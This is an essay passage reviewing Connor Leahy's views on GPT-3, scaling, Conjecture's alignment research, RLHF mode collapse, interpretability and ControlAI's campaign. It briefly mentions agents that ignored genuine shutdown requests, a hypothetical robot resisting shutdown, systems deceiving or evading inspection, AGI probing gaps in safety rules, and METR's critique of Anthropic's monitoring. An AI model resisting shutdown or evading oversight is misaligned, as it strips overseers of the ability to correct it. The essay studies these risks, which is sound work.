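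Marcus did not accept it. In 2021, in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he said that people should stop focusing only on models like GPT-3 because they were "not actually the right solution", and that the models' tendency to produce toxic text would never be fixed. On Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, he explained that he preferred to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, which work with explicit facts and rules.

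Saba's objection, set out in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021), was that a system trained on text cannot recover what the text does not contain. Speakers omit whatever they expect their listeners to know. For example, anyone who hears that Mary enjoyed a sandwich understands that she ate it. The show included "Mary enjoyed a sandwich" among its prompts for GPT-3, and Leahy's interview on the show covered the "missing information problem".

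This seems too hasty, because people often write down what others leave unsaid, and somebody will have mentioned in hundreds of billions of words that people eat sandwiches. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show in mid-2021 that language alone might be enough for a very capable system, and that this was more plausible than most people thought. But he was not sure, and thought it safer to assume that a system would also need images, video and other data, since humans become intelligent with the help of eyes and ears.

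In show 31, Duggar observed that people use machine learning when they cannot write code to do the same job. He and Scarfe then discussed the difference between pattern matching and reasoning, which one listener singled out in *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020). The notes record the topic but not either man's position. The listener called Leahy a "true believer" but agreed with him that GPT-3 does something and deserves to be taken seriously. The listener also thought that nobody had a useful framework for thinking about machine intelligence, such as engineers have for a flight to Mars.

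It is also unclear how far the hosts' views had changed. The notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020) contain the heading "GPT-3, we have changed our minds", with no indication of who had changed their mind or in which direction. Leahy was already enthusiastic, so "we" probably means one or more of the hosts. The next heading is about whether writing prompts could become a new form of software development, which is weak evidence that they had become more impressed.

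### The show's trials

Machine Learning Street Talk's *#031 WE GOT ACCESS TO GPT-3!* (2020) ended with more than half an hour of experiments on GPT-3, which the podcast version left out. The notes list the prompts but not the results. Three of the prompts bear directly on the dispute.

The first concerned sorting in Python, a programming language. A model sorting a long list in one go would run into the limit on steps described above. It could avoid that limit if it can write a short sorting program, because another machine would then do the repetitive work.

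The panel returned several times to a "database prompt", and Leahy's remark about Turing completeness appears under the same heading as a "database example". A database has to apply the same operation exactly to every record, so it is a natural test of whether a model is carrying out a procedure or only imitating it.

The third was the puzzle of what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Saba argued in his 2021 essay that statistics could not settle such cases, because "big" and "small" appear in the same contexts. Yet Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 solved between 88% and 90% of a standard set of 273 similar puzzles. They suspected that 45% of the set had leaked into the training text, but excluding those puzzles lowered the score by less than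 three points. The trophy puzzle is the most famous of its kind, so a correct answer to it alone would have shown very little.

The panel also tried scrambled words, and OpenAI's figures on these tasks support the sceptics. GPT-3 removed stray symbols from a word 67% of the time but restored a reversed word only 0.4% of the time. This may be due more to how GPT-3 receives text, as tokens rather than letters, than to how it reasons.

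### Leahy's timelines

According to Machine Learning Street Talk's description of the first show, Leahy thought in November 2020 that an intelligence explosion was near, with AI systems improving their successors faster and faster. The description gives no date for the explosion. In mid-2021 he told Rutt that AGI was about five to 15 years away. He said that five years earlier any plan for building it had contained steps that amounted to magic, but that he could now see at least a possible solution for each part. Rutt preferred what he took to be the experts' consensus of 30 or 40 years.

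Leahy did not expect everything to happen overnight. He thought that intelligence needed a great deal of computation and data, no matter how clever the algorithm, and that large organisations would build the first intelligent systems. In 2022 he argued that even a 30% chance of AGI within five years was high enough to justify planning for it.

He gave the Future of Life Institute a fuller set of numbers in January 2023, which he called his "joke timeline". He put 30% on AGI within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100. He put 1% on the possibility that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed, for example because GPT-3 needed only a small change. He thought two to five insights were missing, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3.

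His main reason was that progress had repeatedly surprised him. If you can predict that future evidence will shorten your timeline, you should shorten it now. This principle is sound, but it does not tell you how much to shorten it. He said he had shortened his in about 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the account in which he still thought, until he read the GPT-3 paper in 2020, that larger models only memorised. He also pointed to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He thought it came partly from larger brains but mostly from culture, which AI could take in ready-made as training data. He described parts of this as "wild speculation" and his view of intelligence as a folk theory.

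### The record to December 2026

Such scepticism was still common in 2025. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had declared the age of scaling over.

On reasoning, the sceptics were wrong about where this line of research could lead. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The AI systems could not have retrieved these proofs,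 because the proofs did not exist yet. Neural networks found them, though Marcus could fairly point out that symbolic programs checked them.

The evaluation group METR measures a broader kind of progress by estimating the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this time horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, and a 50% success rate is far from dependable. Marcus's complaint about trustworthiness has held up better than his complaint about reasoning, and the agents that ignored genuine shutdown requests also suggest this.

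Researchers also added new training methods along the way, which makes it harder to say how much of this came from scale. Leahy described an early one to Rutt, in which OpenAI trained a model to predict which summaries people would like, then used its scores to train another model to write better ones. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. By 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used it to make a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose answers people preferred to those of the original GPT-3.

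Models also gained the scratch pad that Leahy had hoped for. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that a model with 540 billion parameters solved 57% of school mathematics problems when its prompt included example problems with worked solutions, compared with 18% when the examples had only answers. Small models gained little or nothing, so the method depended on scale. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model called o1 to reason at length before answering. It scored 74% on a mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model.

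Even the fall in loss no longer seems to come from size alone. Marcus had warned in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. The trend did change, but the loss began to fall faster. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Better methods are the most likely explanation. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is still about 300 times the number GPT-3 took.

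GPT-3 was therefore a step towards much more general systems, as Leahy thought, and OpenAI still starts training its models by having them predict text. The strong claim that size would be enough has not held up, and his later view that a few more insights were needed fits the evidence better.

His timelines have also done better than Rutt's 30 or 40 years, although whether they were right depends on what counts as AGI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, thinks society may already have crossed the threshold (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). If AGI has to do the full range of human intellectual work, long software tasks and mathematical proofs are not enough to show that it exists. The window of five to 15 years that Leahy gave in 2021 opened only this year, and the four or five years to which he gave a 30% chance end between January 2027 and January 2028.

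## December 2022: Conjecture and alignment after ChatGPT

Leahy returned to MLST in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, when he was running an alignment company with about twenty employees. His conversation with Scarfe came out the following April as *Avoiding AGI Apocalypse* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2023) and lasts two hours and 40 minutes. According to the show notes, Leahy was worried that AI systems were becoming more powerful and more embedded in society before anyone understood them well enough to make them safe.

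### Paying for alignment research

Leahy founded Conjecture in London with Sid Black, who had also co-founded EleutherAI, and Gabriel Alfour, who had run a company developing software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. The founding statement from Conjecture (2022) lists investors including Nat Friedman, former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month before Leahy's interview. The company raised about $10 million in 2022, and its founders kept complete control.

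Conjecture's founders wanted to sell products because they thought a for-profit company could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. They had no particular product in mind, but a footnote in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* mentions possibilities such as access to useful models or interpretability tools. It adds that the company did not intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities and did not think it would need to. Its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, came out in early 2023.

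Critics later pointed out a weakness in the plan. A rival with a stronger model could copy any successful product and improve on it. Conjecture would then have to train stronger models itself or rent them from the companies whose progress it feared. The show notes mention the challenge of balancing research and product development, but not how Leahy proposed to deal with it.

Fundraising and "inefficiencies in the market" also appear only as headings. Leahy explained his view of markets to the Future of Life Institute in January 2023, using the example of a chief executive's assistant who learns by phone that the boss has died of a heart attack. The assistant would be silly to assume that the share price already reflects the news, because somebody has to trade on it first. A founder who expects AGI soon could reason the same way about an opportunity that everyone else seems to have missed.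 But the assistant knows something that other traders don't, whereas Leahy had much the same evidence about AI as others in the field and interpreted it differently.

Another topic was Conjecture's epistemology team. Epistemology, the study of how people come to know things, matters in alignment because researchers cannot test their ideas on an AGI that does not exist yet. Conjecture planned to map the approaches to alignment and recover ideas that researchers had abandoned too soon. It also set up an incubator for independent researchers under Adam Shimi, but the incubator does not seem to have met its goals. Unlike EleutherAI, Conjecture kept its research private by default and reviewed everything before publication, in case it helped somebody build dangerous systems.

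### RLHF and mode collapse

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, which learns to predict their choices, gives each answer a score r. In the usual version,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. When engineers use these scores to tune the language model, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

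(its original probability) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the original model gives each of ten answers 10% of the time, and one of them scores a point higher than the rest. With β at 1, the tuned model gives that answer 23% of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so 94% of the time, even though that answer would lose more than a quarter of its comparisons with the others. This narrowing to a few answers is called mode collapse.

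The show notes cite Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a pseudonymous researcher called janus, who compared the original GPT-3 with a tuned version, text-davinci-002. Janus asked both models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. A fair draw would give each number a chance of about 1%. The original model's probabilities were fairly close to that, with 42 slightly more likely, but the tuned model gave 97 a much higher probability than the other numbers. Changing the prompt often changed the tuned model's most likely number, which typically had a probability between 10% and 70%. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, the highest number was the most likely. The tuned model did much better when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python.

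Users often want a narrow range of answers. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, it should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five. But a user who asks for random numbers doesn't want 97 over and over. Raters usually judge each answer separately, and a single 97 is a fine answer.

Janus originally blamed RLHF for mode collapse in text-davinci-002, then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train that model. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had used the same human feedback data in a "similar but slightly different" way. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model to imitate answers written by people and answers that raters had given top marks. A later test, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with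 RLHF. Some of the RLHF models gave more varied answers than the models they started from.

Training a model to maximise a score can still narrow its output badly. OpenAI once pushed a model too hard towards text with positive sentiment, and it ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. But the best-known example of narrowed output had a different cause, and janus had discussed it with dozens of people for months before anyone corrected the mistake about its cause. This supports Leahy's complaint that people did not understand these systems, although the confusion arose partly because OpenAI had not published its method.

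### Preferences and ethics

The show notes also list the orthogonality thesis and AI preferences, the contrast between consequentialism (judging actions by their results) and deontology (judging them by duties and rules), and the challenges of the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong that had shaped much of Leahy's thinking. They do not include Scarfe's questions on these subjects or Leahy's answers. According to the notes, Leahy stressed the importance of empathy and warned against anthropomorphic thinking, which here means assuming that a machine has human motives. The warning applies both to optimists who expect a machine to be kind and to pessimists who expect it to crave power or fear death, motives that Leahy's coffee robot did not need in order to resist shutdown.

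Conjecture's early research treated GPT-like models as simulators rather than agents with preferences of their own. A simulator can continue a text in the voice of a pacifist or a general without being either. However, janus noticed that when text-davinci-002's answers collapsed, it behaved more like an agent with a goal than a simulator, though janus did not yet know what this meant. If tuning does make models more like agents, Leahy's arguments about agents apply better to ChatGPT than to GPT-3. But a model favouring one number when asked for a random one is weak evidence that tuning has this effect.

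### Looking inside the network

One of the main hopes behind interpretability is that developers could read a network's goals directly instead of guessing them from its behaviour, which might change in untested situations. Conjecture wanted methods that worked on models with many billions of parameters, and tools to help put alignment proposals into practice. Its plans included finding and editing individual facts inside a language model and training one network to label the parts of another.

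One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In December 2022 a Conjecture team led by Lee Sharkey reported early results with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers elsewhere developed the method further, and in 2024 Anthropic used it to extract millions of features from a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject.

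This is real progress since the interview, but a feature that represents a bridge is much easier to recognise than a long-term goal. The interview also covered deception, and a capable enough system might defeat such inspection.

### Futuristic whack-a-mole

The last topic in the notes is "futuristic whack-a-mole", in which a futurist describes a way AGI might threaten people, somebody else proposes a fix, and the futurist then describes another threat. According to MLST, the problem is that there may be many more scenarios neither of them can think of, especially if the system is smarter than humans.

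Some simple arithmetic shows what this does and does not establish. Let R be the risk before anybody fixes anything, c the share of it that comes from scenarios people have thought of, and f the share of that part which the fixes remove. The remaining risk is

R × (1 − c × f)

If people have thought of 80% of the risk and their fixes remove 90% of that, 28% of the original risk remains. Even perfect fixes would leave 20%. Nobody knows c, so rebutting scenarios one by one cannot show that a system is safe. But this argument doesn't establish the size of R either, which could be as low as one in a million. The case for danger has to rest on something else, such as Leahy's arguments about goals and instrumental convergence.

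Opponents of any technology could make the same argument. Nobody in 1900 could have listed everything that might go wrong with electricity, yet people installed it, learned from the fires and electrocutions, and wrote safety codes. A pessimist who answers every rebuttal by saying there may be other scenarios can never lose the argument, and should at least say what evidence would change his mind.

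Unlike electricity, AGI as Leahy pictured it might search for gaps in its safety rules if its goal conflicted with its makers' wishes, much as a hacker looks for the one hole a company has forgotten to patch. Leahy also thought that society might not survive its first serious mistake with AGI. If he was right about both, the unlisted scenarios matter far more for AGI than for most inventions. However, the whack-a-mole argument assumes both claims without giving evidence for them.

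Some safeguards also work without a list of possible failures. A locked door keeps burglars out whatever they plan to steal, and a system that can't do serious damage is safe even in scenarios nobody has imagined.

Today's safety assessments depend heavily on models having limited abilities. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic made a series of claims to support its conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One was "Threat modeling is sufficient", which the whack-a-mole argument calls into question. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

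In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

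The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, used far more private data and reached a similar conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

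Developers can therefore answer the whack-a-mole objection for now by arguing that their models have limited abilities, but this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers will eventually need good evidence about what their systems would do with greater abilities, and the October review suggests that they do not have it yet.

### Cognitive emulation and Conjecture's critics

In February 2023 Conjecture announced a research programme called cognitive emulation (CoEm). It would now build systems that reason in human-like steps people can follow, and whose limits people can predict, rather than try to align an AGI directly. If this worked, developers would not have to foresee every harmful thing a system might do, because they would know what it was unable to do.

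Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, a June 2023 interview with Leahy, raised the question of whether anyone could build a system exactly as intelligent as a human. Even that might not be enough, because a company could run thousands of copies at once. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem show how much a large group of AI systems can achieve.

Following the steps may also be harder than it sounds. Current models write out their reasoning, but the written steps don't always cause the answer. In a CoEm system they would have to, and the system would probably also have to stay nearly as useful, or customers would buy something else.

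Also in June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought most of its research was low quality and that its researchers often stated speculative ideas too confidently. They said the company had grown too fast, from four people to at least 22, before it had a promising result. They found CoEm extremely ambitious and hard to judge because Conjecture was withholding the details. They also accused Leahy of presenting the company differently to different audiences, but outsiders cannot check this because the critics' sources asked for confidentiality.

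Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece" that relied on outdated plans and private discussions. It agreed that its research output had been weak and noted that it had already said so publicly. One outside reader defended the company, saying it had labelled much of its work preliminary and was deliberately trying many ideas in the hope that one would succeed. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone.

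The success of sparse autoencoders suggests that the verdict on the research was somewhat too harsh. But Conjecture benefited little from that success, because Sharkey and many of its other interpretability researchers left after the switch to CoEm. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have kept training large networks that nobody can fully understand.

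### The Compendium and ControlAI

In its reply to the critics, Conjecture had also argued that anyone who wanted to slow the race between AI companies should push for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leahy gradually made pushing for a ban his main work. He debated Joscha Bach and George Hotz on MLST in 2023 and Guillaume Verdon in 2024. In March 2025 he returned to the show with Alfour to discuss "The Compendium", their long online document about the dangers of superintelligence.

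Leahy had introduced the document to the Future of Life Institute in a late 2024 interview that covered the motives of AI companies, the need for a science of intelligence, and the idea that AI is "grown, not written". Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules the finished network follows. On Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), he and Alfour warned of "intelligence domination", in which a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity much as humans have subordinated other animals. The comparison illustrates how much power a gap in intelligence can give. It is less helpful for predicting whether an AI would use that power as people did, since humans evolved by competing for food and territory and AI systems did not.

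In 2026 Leahy stepped down as chief executive of Conjecture and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. In his new role, he spoke from Washington on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. Conjecture's status is less clear. In March 2026 the newest article on its website was the roadmap from December 2024.

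Leahy told Modern CTO that AI companies were building systems they expected to surpass humans, without knowing how to control them. He also made a more political argument, which would hold even if the systems were easy to control. He said technology companies already shape how people date, talk to their friends and discuss politics, and voters have no say in it. He thought the same thing was happening with AI, faster and with more at stake.

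According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. Few politicians had heard of the campaign's idea in 2020, so this is a considerable political achievement, though it is not evidence that the idea is right.

A ban would prevent the unforeseen scenarios in whack-a-mole by stopping anyone from building the system. But ControlAI defines superintelligent AI as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and no regulator can measure that before the system exists. The law would need a test that applies earlier. The computing power used in training is one of the easier things to measure, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of ability, so any fixed limit would soon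 be out of date.
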